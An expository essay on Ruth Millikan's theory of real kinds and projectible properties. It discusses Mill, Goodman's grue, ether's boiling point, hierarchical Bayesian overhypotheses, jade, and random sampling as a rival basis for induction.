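# Ruth Millikan on Real Kinds and Learning from a Few Encounters

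## What Millikan means by a real kind

For Ruth Garrett Millikan, a real kind is a group whose members are alike in many respects for one common reason found in the world, so what a person learns about a few members is a guide to the rest. Cats form a real kind, so someone who watches one cat eat a fish can expect other cats to eat fish too, an example Millikan gives in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000). Red triangular objects do not form a real kind, and Millikan points out in *Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014) that someone who finds that one of them tastes sweet has learned nothing about the taste of the next.

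Both inferences go from an observed member of a group to an unobserved one, and we cannot distinguish them by logic alone. The difference must lie in the groups themselves, cats and red triangular things. Some properties of a cat also don't carry over to other cats. For example, someone who meets a black cat has no reason to expect the next one to be black. Philosophers call a property projectible over a group when one can properly infer it from observed members to unobserved ones, so eating fish is projectible over cats and being black is not.

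Millikan, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, returned to the profession in 1983 after raising children and published her first book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, a year later. She is best known for her part in teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a representation is about by the functions of the systems that make and use it. For Millikan, a thing's proper function is the effect for which its ancestors or models were kept and reproduced. Hearts both pump and thump, but earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping, so pumping is the function, even of a heart that fails to pump. In their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Millikan, Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) use beavers to show how she gets from functions to meaning. When a beaver slaps its tail, the others flee. This practice spread because it saved beavers from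 danger, and a slap can do that only where there is danger, so the slap represents danger. Fleeing beavers also need oxygen, but the slap doesn't represent oxygen, because the time and place of slaps vary with danger, not oxygen. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, credits Millikan with bringing history into the theory of functions through copying, and adds that not everyone accepts the result.

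Millikan's theory of kinds is largely separate from her teleosemantics. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, expected readers who knew only her teleosemantics to find the themes of the 2000 book new.

### Mill, Russell and the inexhaustible kind

The contrast between cats and red triangular things is older than Millikan. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill contrasted white things with animals, plants and sulphur. He held that white things share only whiteness and whatever depends on it, while the common properties of animals or of sulphur have no known end. Mill wrote that "a hundred generations have not exhausted" the common properties of animals or plants (quoted in Millikan's 1999 paper *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*), and that enquirers keep looking, fully confident of finding more, including properties that the known ones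 do not imply. He called such a class a "real Kind".

Bertrand Russell observed in *Human Knowledge* (1948) that people need little evidence to generalize about such a class. After hearing half a dozen seals bark, we expect other seals to bark. Russell also saw that some members may lack some of the kind's properties. Manx cats, for example, have no tails but are still cats. Millikan adopts Russell's comparison, reported earlier by the philosopher Ian Hacking, of a natural kind to a neighbourhood in topology, where every member lies close to a great many others.

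The history from Mill through Russell to Millikan may not be continuous. Magnus (2013), in *No Grist for Mill on Natural Kinds*, argues that Mill's kinds had little influence in the twentieth century, and that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, whose work launched the present interest in natural kinds, did not clearly engage with what was left of Mill's tradition. Millikan's citations partly fit this account, since she takes the sentence about a hundred generations from an essay that Hacking published in 1991. She still uses Mill's name for the idea. In *Unicepts*, a short, late statement of her position, she writes that most kinds recognised in common life and in science are real kinds in Mill's sense.

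Mill's test was how many properties the members share. Millikan also asks why they share them, and she thinks Mill must have supposed that something in nature corresponds to the enquirers' confidence.

### The definition

A real kind must have many projectible properties, meaning properties that carry over from one member to another. Millikan remarks that no science consists of one generalisation, and scientists make a great many about each kind they study. Veterinary students spend years learning the anatomy, physiology and behaviour of cats, and nearly all of it concerns cats in general.

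The carrying over must also happen for a reason. A nominal class is a group defined only by its members' shared properties, with no further reason for them to be alike, so an induction over it can come out true only by luck. Loosening the list of properties does not help. Many psychologists hold that everyday words such as "bird" have no fixed list and pick out whatever sufficiently resembles a typical example. Millikan calls such groups "blurry classes" in *Thoughts of Real Kinds* and still counts them as classes, because membership depends on properties alone.

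This part of the definition depends on there being a difference between a law of nature and a generalisation that merely happens to hold everywhere. Philosophers since Hume have asked what that difference is. Millikan sets the question aside and openly assumes that nature contains such a difference, whether or not people are any good at detecting it. Her theory of kinds therefore gives no answer to anyone who doubts that the difference exists.

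Millikan's clearest account of what must make a kind's members alike is in her *Reply to Boyd on "Historical Kinds and the 'Special Sciences'"*, which answers comments by the philosopher Richard Boyd on the 1999 paper. A kind is natural, she writes, when "the very same principle throughout" explains, for each pair of members, why they are alike in a number of respects. It is not enough that every member's properties have some explanation. Suppose one process makes half the members of a group alike, an unrelated process makes the other half alike, and the two halves happen to match. An observer can generalise safely within either half, but has no grounds for generalising from one half to the other, even when the conclusion is true.

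Putting the point in terms of pairs also allows for exceptions. The principle explains why any two cats are likely to share many properties, but different pairs may share different ones, so no single property has to belong to every cat.

For Millikan, the principle explains, in the first instance, why the members of a kind are alike, not why they have the properties they do. Her example is a photocopy. Someone who understands copying machines knows why a copy is like its original, even when both sheets are face down. That person may have no idea what is on the sheets, or why the original has those marks. The opposite is also possible. Someone might know exactly how two typists came to type two letters, and so be able to explain every mark on both, but regard the match between the letters as chance. The explanation of the likeness is what matters for a learner, because when one sheet is a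 copy of the other, anyone who reads one knows what is on both.

The photocopy also helps explain why Mill's enquirers were confident about properties that nobody had discovered yet. If there is a reason why cats are alike, it can also make them alike in ways no one has examined. Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, borrows an example from the psychologists Susan Gelman and John Coley. A person who learns that one cat has a substance called cytosine inside it may well decide that other cats have it too, even without knowing what cytosine is.

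Millikan calls the principle that unites a kind its ground, or more loosely its glue. She makes no claim about how many sorts of ground there are, and draws only one division among them. Some grounds lie in a shared nature, as with chemical compounds. Others lie in causal links among the members, or between the members and the same models or surroundings, as with cats. The ground also determines membership. Millikan holds that a thing that closely resembles the members of a kind is still not one of them unless it resembles them for the same reason they resemble one another. An animal can belong to several kinds at once, some of them inside others.

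A person can have a concept of cats without understanding what their ground is, or even that they have one. On Millikan's account, the ground produces the cluster of properties, and a cluster without a ground would not be a real kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* therefore describes her view only loosely when it lists her beside Boyd as a source for the idea that kinds might reduce to clusters of properties.

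### Richer and poorer kinds

Developmental psychologists had already noticed that we can learn more from some categories than from others. Gelman and Coley spoke of "rich inductive potential", and Ellen Markman described a continuum with "bird" at one end, "white thing" at the other and "chair" in between. Millikan replaces the continuum with two scales, one for how many inferences a kind supports and one for how reliable those inferences are. A kind can be high on one scale and low on the other. Cats support an enormous number of inferences, but most are only probable, since some cats may dislike fish. Cubes of solid material, which Millikan also counts as a real kind, support rather few inferences, mainly about how they balance and fit together, but these are rarely wrong.

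In her 1998 article, Millikan put Markman's "white thing" off the scale altogether because, she said, there was nothing to learn about it. Two commentators, Cangelosi and Parisi, objected that white gets dirty easily. Millikan accepted the correction in her published reply, *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, and added that white shows up in dim light, stays cool in sunlight and tends to dazzle. The concession does little damage to her account. Mill had already granted that white things share whatever depends on their whiteness, and these few facts are far less than there is to learn about an animal species. But they do show that the definition, which requires "many respects", cannot by itself mark exactly where real kinds begin.

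Millikan does not think there is such a point. Some things are better subjects for learning than others, and some are too marginal to bother with. Many also have vague edges. Water shades into mud, and people may dispute whether a particular conflict is a war, but one can still learn stable things about water and war from the clear cases. Papineau and Shea find a further measure in the 2000 book, namely whether the learner has a substance template, a grasp of which dimensions stay constant for things of that sort. A person who knows that aluminium is a chemical element knows that its density will carry over from sample to sample but its shape will not.

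### Dots in a space of properties

In *Beyond Concepts* (2017) Millikan presents the same idea as a picture, which Bar-On describes in *Summary Notes*, a text that Millikan lightly edited. The picture is a graph with a separate dimension for every way in which things can vary, such as weight, colour and temperature. Each ordinary physical object, as it is at a given time, is a dot whose position gives its value on each dimension. When all the objects there are have been entered, almost the whole graph is still empty, and the dots lie mostly in clumps, close together along many dimensions at once. Rabbits form one clump and Gothic cathedrals another.

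Millikan holds that this structure is what makes everyday induction work. A person who glimpses an animal's long ears and white tail learns a few of its coordinates. If the only dots near those values belong to rabbits, then the animal's other coordinates, such as its body temperature and the layout of its gut, must fall within a narrow range, even though the person can't see them. Someone who learns that a thing is red and triangular also learns two coordinates, but the dots that share those two are spread out along all the remaining dimensions, so the person can't infer the thing's other properties.

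Millikan holds that so much of the space is empty because the things that exist tend to persist or to produce more things like themselves. Reproduction and mass production create large numbers of similar objects, which use up materials and places that other sorts of object might have taken. The resulting clumps have irregular shapes, fade into one another and contain smaller clumps, and some branch over time. A single rabbit forms its own small clump because its successive stages lie close together in the space.

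A graph of this kind shows where the dots are but not why they are there. Dots might cluster by chance, or for two unrelated reasons, and the clump would look the same. Millikan therefore keeps her earlier condition that a clump counts as a real kind only if one reason explains the clustering.

### From "secondary substance" to "clump"

Millikan uses different names for nearly the same thing in different works. In 1984 she wrote of "secondary substances", a phrase from Aristotle's *Categories*, where a primary substance is an individual, such as a particular horse, and a secondary substance is a kind, such as horse. One of her examples was a model of car. In 1998 and 2000 her central term was "substance" alone, meaning anything that lets us use what we learn about it in one encounter on other encounters, where this is no accident. An encounter is one occasion of meeting the thing, directly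 or through signs of it. Substances in this sense include real kinds such as mice, stuffs such as milk, and individuals such as Mama. Millikan groups them because a learner gains from all of them in the same way. In the 1999 paper, which concerns the sciences, she writes mostly of natural kinds.

Millikan's 2017 book introduced the terms "clump" and "clot". A clot is a clump whose members are alike because of causal connections among them and the support of a lasting environment. The book also introduced "unicept", which names something in the mind rather than a kind. Millikan had earlier used "concept" for a person's ability to recognise a substance again. She now uses "unitracker" for the mechanism by which a person recognises one thing as the same, and "unicept" for the mental element that links the information gathered this way. As philosophers usually understand concepts, many people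 can share one. Millikan insists that each unicept belongs to one person, so two people who know about the same rabbits have separate unicepts of them.

### Kinds and the thoughts about them

For Millikan, people discover real kinds, which exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. The definition of a substance mentions learning, and in her reply to the commentators she describes substance as "at root an epistemological category", while Papineau and Shea call it a metaphysical one. Both descriptions can be correct. Calling a mushroom poisonous describes what it would do if eaten, but it is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. Similarly, cats would be good subjects for learning in a world with no learners. Human interests affect which kinds people bother to recognise, and Papineau and Shea stress that these are a small selection of the kinds that exist.

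Crawford Elder, whose essay Ryder and colleagues summarise, accepts Millikan's realism about kinds but thinks it fails for individuals. Millikan would say that where one person sits, there is also an adolescent and a mass of human tissue, each with its own beginning and end. She wrote in 1984 that people have considerable freedom in how they divide the world into lasting wholes. Elder thinks this makes the persistence of objects depend on us. Millikan replies that the overlapping objects all exist already. The way people's words and concepts were selected determines which objects they pick out, but picking an object out does not create it.

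If kinds do not depend on thought for their existence, something else has to explain how a thought comes to be about one kind rather than another. Millikan uses teleosemantics to explain this. When a frog snaps up an air-gun pellet, pellets do not become its prey, because the reflex is not for catching pellets. Likewise, a person's concept of cats is a concept of the real kind that the mechanism behind it has the function of recognising, not of everything the person takes for a cat. Papineau and Shea note that Millikan means this account of concepts to be compatible with other theories of where the purposes of human abilities come from. Her account of kinds depends on teleosemantics even less, since a philosopher who rejected the whole theory of proper functions would still have to explain why what we learn from one cat tends to hold for the next.

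## Chemical kinds and the boiling point of ether

Diethyl ether boils at about 34.6 °C under normal atmospheric pressure. In her 1999 paper, Millikan uses this example to show how few observations we need to learn about some kinds. A chemist who has found the boiling point of one pure sample of ether has found the boiling point of ether. The chemist may still repeat the experiment, but only to check for measurement error, since any other pure sample would boil at the same temperature under the same pressure.

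Cats differ in weight, so someone who wants the average has to weigh many cats, not one cat ten times. With ether, ten readings of the boiling point from one flask are as good as one reading from each of ten flasks, as long as all the ether is pure. If some alcohol has got into the flask, every reading from it will be off, and it may take a fresh flask to reveal the problem. A chemist who finds the problem this way has corrected a mistake about what was in the flask, not discovered that ether varies.

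The claim that pure ether has a constant boiling point is empirical, because chemists can check purity by density and chemical reactions, and samples that pass those checks turn out to boil at the same temperature. Chemists also use boiling points to check purity. If they had no other check, they would throw out every sample that boiled at the wrong temperature, and the claim would be true by definition. Using several checks fits the account in *Thoughts of Real Kinds*, where no way of recognising a kind is more definitional than any other, although some sets of properties may prove to be reliable signs of a particular chemical.

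### A structure and what follows from it

Ether is what Millikan calls an eternal kind, a real kind whose members are alike because they share a nature from which other properties follow by natural law. In chemistry, this nature is a molecular structure. An ether molecule has an oxygen atom in the middle, with a short carbon chain on either side. These molecules attract one another weakly, so it takes little heat to separate them and the liquid boils at a low temperature. A butanol molecule contains exactly the same atoms, but its oxygen is at the end of a single chain and has a hydrogen atom attached. Butanol molecules attract one another much more strongly, so butanol boils at about 118 °C. The boiling point depends on how the atoms are arranged as well as which atoms they are.

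Ether's boiling point also depends on pressure, so it is lower on a mountain than at sea level. This is consistent with *Thoughts of Real Kinds*, which allows for structures that produce certain properties only under certain conditions. Lower pressure affects every sample of ether in the same way.

Ether from a hospital in 1850 and ether from a laboratory next year will boil at the same temperature, even if neither sample has anything to do with the other. According to Millikan's 2017 book, as Bar-On reports it, more members of an eternal kind can always turn up at separate places and times. Millikan's examples there are water, quartz and glucose. Photocopies, by contrast, match because one sheet was copied from the other, which does not explain the marks on either. Ether's structure explains both why each sample boils at 34.6 °C and why two samples, which share that structure, boil at the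 same temperature.

Generalisations about eternal kinds also have no exceptions. If the structure and the laws together produce a property, everything with the structure must have it. Millikan remarks that if cats were an eternal kind, Manx cats would have to have tails. An eternal kind is a class as well as a real kind, because all its members share the few basic properties that account for the rest.

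Millikan's account of eternal kinds draws on two categories that Hacking named after the philosophers Peirce and Leibniz. As she uses them, both sorts of kind have essential properties from which all their other properties follow by natural law. In a Leibniz-kind, the essential property is an underlying structure, as in ether. In a Peirce-kind, the laws connect relatively superficial properties. Her cubes of solid material seem to fit this description, since the way they stack follows from their visible shape. Hacking drew the distinction in terms of what people know, and Millikan adapts it to describe the kinds themselves. She counts both sorts as eternal and holds that physics and chemistry deal only with these.

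### What the chemist already knows

The structure of ether explains why one sample is a good guide to the others, but it can't be what entitles a chemist to rely on one sample. Chemists were measuring boiling points before anyone knew the structure of a molecule. They also knew not to expect other samples to share certain properties, such as the volume and current temperature of the ether in a particular flask.

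This knowledge came from other compounds, such as water and alcohol. Chemists had tested many samples of each and found that all samples of a compound boil at the same temperature, which differs from compound to compound. They could then expect a new compound to have a single boiling point too, without knowing what it would be. Millikan calls this a second-order induction, which goes from some kinds to other kinds rather than from some members of a kind to other members, as an ordinary induction does. She thinks second-order inductions underlie all of what the historian Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", the routine research done within a settled framework. A zoologist who counts the chromosomes of one leopard frog relies on the same reasoning.

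Once the chemist has made the second-order induction, the step from one sample to all ether is a deduction. If all samples of any one compound boil at the same temperature, and this sample of ether boils at 34.6 °C, then all ether boils at 34.6 °C. The chemist could still be wrong about the measurement or the generalisation about compounds. But a great deal of evidence supports the generalisation, so the chemist isn't relying on a single observation alone. Millikan says only that compounds are uniform "for the most part", and some do break down before they can boil. She is similarly careful in her 2000 book, where she writes that "one careful observation" is often enough to settle a substance's melting point or tensile strength.

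Boiling point is what philosophers call a determinable, a dimension on which things can take different values, and 34.6 °C is a determinate, one of those values. Millikan defines a determinable as a set of alternatives that exclude one another, so that being coloured is being red or blue or green, and so on. The chemist knows from the second-order induction over earlier chemistry that this determinable has a fixed value for each compound, and learns the determinate from the sample.

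A person who knows which determinables stay constant for a sort of substance has a substance template for it, and so knows which questions to ask. It makes sense to ask how tall Mama is, but not how tall gold is. Some categories are useful almost entirely as templates. Millikan says there is very little to learn about animals in general, because they are interesting for the species they divide into. But someone who recognises a creature as an animal knows to ask how big it grows and what organs it has, and can answer for the whole species after observing one or a few members. The extreme case may be "physical object", since a physical object must have some mass and position but need not have any particular ones.

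Millikan also thinks that the learner's templates correspond to something in the world. In her 2017 book she calls it a real category, a kind whose members are themselves kinds. According to Bar-On's notes, the members of a real kind share determinates, while the members of a real category share determinables, each of which has a stable value for each member. Ether is a real kind and chemical compound is a real category. The distinction is relative, because the same group can be both. Cats share determinates, which makes them a real kind, but each cat also has a coat colour that stays much the same for life. Anyone who can recognise cats therefore has a template for learning about individual cats, and won't expect a cat to change colour.

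Templates also change what makes a kind a good subject for learning. In her reply to commentators, Millikan distinguishes how many inductions about a kind would succeed from how many a person knows to attempt, and she thinks the latter matters more. Without templates, a learner would need dozens of observations of each new species or compound to check whether each trait is stable.

A template can still mislead someone who applies it to the wrong group. Millikan points out that red sulphur is an allotrope, a distinct form of the element with its own set of properties, and not just sulphur that happens to be red. The common crystalline forms of sulphur melt a few degrees apart, so measuring one sample of one form does not give a chemist the melting point of sulphur in general. In Millikan's late statement of her position, the boundaries of real kinds determine how far reliable inductions can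 go. Here the relevant kind is the allotrope, so the chemist can reliably extend the result only to other samples of the same form.

### Goodman's emeralds and marbles

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had shown in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) why learners need some guide to what they should generalise. He invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that any emeralds nobody examines before 2050 are blue. Everyone expects those emeralds to be green. Goodman called the problem of justifying this expectation the new riddle of induction.

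Goodman's own solution appealed to past practice. People have often projected "green" and never "grue", so "green" is better entrenched in their language. Millikan assumes instead that whether a property is projectible depends on its nature, so speakers could not make "grue" projectible even by using it for centuries. Her claim is about what projectibility is, and doesn't help a learner identify which properties are projectible.

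Goodman's account of induction also included overhypotheses, which closely resemble Millikan's templates. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, begin from his example. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some held only black marbles and the others only white. The person then draws one black marble from a new bag. They can now reasonably think that all the marbles in this bag are black, because the other bags support the overhypothesis that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour. The case of ether has the same structure, with compounds in place of bags, samples in place of marbles and boiling point in place of colour.

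Kemp and colleagues point out that the emptied bags support two overhypotheses, that every bag is uniform in colour and that every bag is either all black or all white. A learner who draws a green marble from a new bag can use the first to predict that the rest are green, but the second is no help. The chemist is often in this position, since a new compound may well boil at a temperature that no known compound shares. The chemist therefore has to carry over the determinable, boiling point, from the known compounds rather than a list of values already seen.

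### How much one case is worth

A calculation, which is not Millikan's own, can illustrate how much difference the higher-level knowledge makes. Take a property that a thing either has or lacks, and let *p* be the share of a kind's members that have it. A learner who meets a new kind doesn't know its *p*, but may have a view about how *p* varies from kind to kind. A Beta(*a*, *a*) distribution is a convenient way to express this view. When *a* is small, most kinds have a *p* close to 0 or 1, so their members are nearly uniform. When *a* is large, most kinds have a *p* close to one half, so their members are mixed. In both cases *p* averages one half, so the learner starts with even odds that the first member will have the property.

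Suppose that it does. The probability that the next member also has the property equals the probability that two members both have it, divided by the probability that one does. For this distribution, the probability for two is (*a* + 1)/(2(2*a* + 1)) and the probability for one is 1/2, so the result is

(*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1).

One positive case raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.92 if kinds are nearly uniform (*a* = 0.1), but only to about 0.52 if they are mixed (*a* = 10). After *n* positive cases in a row, the probability is (*a* + *n*)/(2*a* + *n*), so a learner who expects mixed kinds needs a hundred positive cases in a row to become as confident as a learner who expects nearly uniform kinds is after one.

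The contrast is larger for boiling points because they can take many values, not just two. Suppose there are a hundred possible values, all equally likely at the start, and the two degrees of uniformity are the same as before. Under the many-valued version of the same distribution (the Dirichlet distribution), one measurement raises the probability that the next sample will have the observed value from 0.01 to about 0.83 if kinds are nearly uniform, but only to about 0.06 if they are mixed.

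In these terms, a chemist's template amounts to a small *a* for boiling point and a large *a* for volume. Neither number is specific to ether. But the calculation doesn't require a ground. If all the known kinds had been uniform by coincidence, a learner with the same records could arrive at the same small *a* and be just as confident about the next kind. Millikan would say this learner could be right only by luck.

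The calculation also takes *a* as given. Kemp and colleagues show how a learner could estimate it using a hierarchical Bayesian model, a statistical model that draws conclusions at several levels at once. The lowest level describes the proportions of colours in each bag. The level above describes bags in general, with one quantity for how uniform they tend to be and another for the average mix of colours. In one simulation, they replaced the bags with 20 imaginary tribes and gave the model data on 20 members of each. Skin colour was the same throughout each tribe, while rates of obesity ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. They then gave it data on one member of a new tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Its expected share of brown-skinned people in that tribe was 0.99, but it needed many more observations before it predicted that most of the tribe were obese. People had made similar judgements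 in an earlier experiment.

For comparison, the researchers ran a version that could not learn about tribes in general. It gave 0.75 for both skin colour and obesity, no matter how much the 20 earlier tribes had differed in either respect. The formula above gives the same value for *a* = 0.5, which matches that version's fixed settings.

### Where templates come from

A template is itself the product of an induction, which could lead to a regress. A chemist concludes from known compounds that new ones will have constant boiling points. But known compounds have other features in common, such as having been studied by Europeans, and the chemist doesn't expect every new compound to share those. The chemist seems to need a further template to identify which features of compounds to generalise, and then another to support that one.

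Mill thought that induction could begin without such support. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *inductive science*, he held that simple generalisations accumulate and reinforce one another until they justify the second-order conclusion that all phenomena are uniform and have discoverable causes. That conclusion supports more demanding methods, in which an enquirer lists the possible causes of something and eliminates them one by one. This explains how weak inductions could lead to stronger ones, but the principle that everything has a cause is too general for a chemist to infer from it that a substance's boiling point, unlike its volume, is the same from sample to sample.

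Kemp and colleagues address the regress with a model in which the same observations are evidence about both particular bags and bags in general, so a learner doesn't have to settle the facts about particular bags first. They compared different ways of dividing 64 marbles among bags that were each uniform in colour. Two marbles from each of 32 bags gave the model the strongest evidence that bags in general are uniform. Thirty-two marbles from each of two bags gave strong evidence about those two bags but much weaker evidence about bags in general. One marble from each of 64 bags gave no evidence about uniformity, since there was nothing within any bag to compare. If the same holds for chemistry, a beginner who wants to know whether boiling points are constant should test two samples each of many compounds rather than many samples of a few.

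A learner can even find out about bags in general before learning much about any particular bag. When the model received pairs of marbles from 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed, its estimates of the proportions in any particular bag remained uncertain, but it gave a fairly high probability that bags tend to be mixed. This bears on a difficulty in Millikan's account. Millikan writes that a person needs a grasp of rough templates before having genuine concepts of substances, but a learner would seem to need some knowledge of substances to form a template. If the two can develop together, the account is not circular. Millikan can accept this, because she holds that concepts improve by degrees and that there is no moment at which one becomes complete.

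A second model by Kemp and colleagues also inferred the number of templates. They gave it two examples from each of four categories. Two categories contained solid things that matched in shape, and the other two contained non-solid things that matched in material. They did not specify how to group the categories or how many groups to form. The model grouped the solid categories together and the non-solid ones together, then generalised by shape from a new solid thing and by material from a new non-solid one. This is close to discovering two real categories in Millikan's sense, though from a very small and tidy data set.

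The regress still has to stop somewhere, and Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that someone must specify the top-level assumptions in advance. They hope to make those assumptions so weak that nobody would object to them, and they report that changing the main one had little effect on the model's general predictions. But the researchers also chose the dimensions, such as colour and shape, and specified which marbles came from which bag. A child gets no list of dimensions, and a chemist has to work out which samples are the same compound.

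Millikan thinks learning probably starts with some inborn equipment. Replying to the commentator Boyer, she agrees that people may have built-in ways of keeping track of different sorts of substance, including a head start in recognising animals as animals. A child with such a start can learn about a few species and use them to improve the template. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone for boiling points in particular, so chemists had to learn that part of their template by comparing samples. Together, inborn dispositions and learning at several levels plausibly explain how a person could come to have templates without having an endless series of them.

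Neither of them solves Goodman's riddle, which applies to templates as much as to emeralds. Suppose we define a sample's "groiling point" as its boiling point if someone measures it before 2050, and as 25 degrees below its boiling point otherwise. In every compound that chemists have tested, the groiling point has been as constant as the boiling point. The same evidence would therefore support a second-order induction on groiling points, which would lead us to expect a fresh sample of ether measured in 2050 to boil at 59.6 °C. More data collected before that date cannot settle the matter. Millikan prefers boiling points because she assumed from the start that some properties are projectible by nature, whether or not anyone can prove which. If she is right, a chemist who projects boiling points succeeds because of how ether is, without having to answer Goodman first.

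## Jade and other classes whose members are alike by accident

Jade is two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron, while jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Both can be green or white, and both take a high polish and are very hard to break. Europeans took them for one stone until 1863, when the French mineralogist Alexis Damour analysed them and found that they differ chemically.

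Hilary Putnam made jade a standard example in philosophy, and Millikan uses it in her 1999 paper to show that a group can share many properties without being a real kind. The two minerals called jade, nephrite and jadeite, have much in common, but "not for any univocal reason". A chemist can explain from their shared structure why two pieces of nephrite are alike, and can do the same for two pieces of jadeite. But the chemist has to explain the properties of nephrite and jadeite separately, and the match between them is a coincidence.

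A carver who has worked only with nephrite might infer that jadeite, being jade too, is also hard to break. That is true, but the two stones are tough for different reasons. Nephrite is a mat of fine interwoven fibres, while jadeite has interlocking grains. The carver might also find that nephrite is about 3.0 times as dense as water and infer the same about jadeite. That is false, since jadeite is about 3.3 times as dense as water. The evidence is equally good in both cases, and the carver can't tell from it which inference will succeed. Millikan concludes that even when an inference from nephrite to jadeite comes out true, a common nature is not the reason. She adds that no empirical science could have jade as its subject, and she says the same of water and its imaginary lookalike in Putnam's Twin Earth story.

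Jade is an imperfect example. Both minerals are arguably tough for roughly the same reason, because a crack has to take a winding path through either of them. People also called jadeite "jade" because it resembled nephrite, so it is no coincidence that the two share the properties that buyers and carvers cared about. But neither point helps the carver much. The winding crack explains only one likeness, and a real kind needs a reason for many. People's choice of stones explains only the likenesses they chose them for, which do not include density.

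Millikan's paper opposes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's views on science. In a passage she quotes, he points out that any two things, however different in structure, have indefinitely many properties in common, and asks why some of these should not support the laws of a science. Millikan thinks such laws would be based on properties that things share only by accident.

### Red triangles and opaque liquids

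We can learn even less about red triangular objects from one of them than we can about jade from one piece. In her 1998 article, Millikan gives similar examples, including the red square, the two-inch malleable object and the opaque liquid. She says that nothing we learn about one of these applies to the next, except what applies to one part of the description taken separately. An opaque liquid hides whatever lies at the bottom of the glass because it is opaque, and takes the shape of the glass because it is liquid. Milk is an opaque liquid, but someone who finds that one glass of milk goes sour in the heat has learned something about other milk.

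Whether a description picks out a mere class depends on the world, so *Thoughts of Real Kinds* is right to say only that there is probably no reason for the red triangles to be alike in other ways. In a town where nearly every red triangular object is a road sign, someone who finds that one is made of metal could safely bet that the next one is too, because manufacturers made the signs to one design. The bet would fail for a red, triangular slice of watermelon. The inference works only for the road signs, so the real kind is the road sign, and the red triangle is just a good way to spot one in that town.

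### A collection of jade stones

An illustration with invented figures shows what more evidence can and cannot do for someone who generalises about jade. Half of the stones in a large collection are nephrite and half are jadeite. A visitor tests a nephrite stone from elsewhere and finds that it glows under an ultraviolet lamp. As it happens, all nephrite glows, but only 30 per cent of jadeite does, because the glow in jadeite comes from an impurity that most of it lacks. The visitor then draws a stone at random from the collection. The probability that it glows is

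0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

Suppose the visitor first tests another hundred nephrite stones from elsewhere, and all of them glow. The probability that the stone from the collection will glow is still 0.65. The extra tests do not change the first half of the sum, because one stone was enough to establish it for anyone who knew that the glow does not vary within nephrite. They do not change the second half either, unless the visitor has some reason to think that jadeite resembles nephrite in this respect.

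A visitor who thinks jade is one mineral will not see this. This visitor expects kinds to be nearly uniform (*a* = 0.1), so the formula in the discussion of ether puts their confidence that the next piece of jade will glow at about 0.92 after one glowing stone and about 0.999 after 101. The visitor was already overconfident after one stone, and the next 100 increased that overconfidence.

Sorting the stones by density would help much more, because density shows whether a stone is nephrite, and so whether the probability is 1 or 0.3. One encounter is then enough for the visitor to know whether the stones in the nephrite half of the collection glow. Millikan's point about jade concerns which stones we can learn about from one nephrite sample.

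### Random samples

But the visitor could instead draw stones at random from the collection itself. About 97 per cent of random samples of 100 stones would contain between 55 and 75 that glow. The visitor would therefore very probably get within ten percentage points of the true proportion, without knowing that jade is two minerals or that minerals have structures. For a 95 per cent chance of getting within five points, the visitor would need about 350 stones. This works because, as a matter of arithmetic, most large samples of any population resemble the population, whether or not its members resemble one another.

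The same goes for red triangular objects. If someone could list them all and draw several hundred at random, the share of sweet ones in the sample would be a good guide to the share overall. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* rules this out. It says that mere classes "are not things one can learn anything at all about by induction", and allows only that we could examine every member separately. But random sampling lets us learn about a mere class without examining every member. A pollster who correctly predicts an election from a random sample of voters is not just lucky, even if the voters have little in common.

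The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith builds on this contrast in "Induction, Samples, and Kinds" (2011). According to *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, Slater and Borghini's introduction to the volume that contains the essay, he thinks philosophers have failed to distinguish two ways of generalising. The first depends on how properties are connected, and the naturalness of kinds matters to it. If a substance's boiling point depends on its molecular structure, a chemist who establishes the connection in a single sample can generalise to all samples of the substance, and the number of samples is in principle irrelevant. The second depends on the quality of the sample, which should be broad and random, and the naturalness of kinds plays no significant part in it.

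Godfrey-Smith also thinks that his distinction explains much of what is puzzling about Goodman's "grue". According to Slater and Borghini, he treats it as an observation selection effect, in which the way someone collects evidence affects what they find. Someone who studies a pond with a coarse net will catch only large fish, and should not conclude that the pond has no small ones. Grue emeralds are a stranger case of this effect. An emerald that someone examines today is green, and so grue. If nobody had examined it before 2050, it would still have been green, but not grue. Examining emeralds today makes them grue, so the examined ones are a poor guide to whether the rest are grue.

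Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, turn this into a precise condition, which they call domain stability. They consider a sample drawn at random from a fixed population, and require that the objects' properties do not depend on which objects are sampled, apart from the property of being in the sample. When sampling is random and domain stability holds, a property's frequency in a large sample is a reliable guide to its frequency in the population, even for very artificial properties. In one set of simulations, the property was membership in a set of objects that the computer had picked at random. These objects had nothing else in common, but their share of a sample still matched their share of the population. Thorn and Schurz conclude that a property need not be natural for us to generalise about it.

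Thorn and Schurz did find a small advantage for natural categories when samples are small. For each run, they generated a million objects with values on four dimensions, clustered around eight prototypes that stood for natural kinds. They then divided the objects into categories in two ways. One cut the first dimension into eight equal slices, and the other used a standard clustering method to group the objects in the sample by overall similarity. Across 100,000 runs for each of six sample sizes, they compared each category's share of the sample with its share of the million. The similarity-based categories gave smaller errors in small samples, and the advantage faded as the samples grew. Thorn and Schurz suggest that even a small difference could matter to the survival of a creature that has to act on little evidence.

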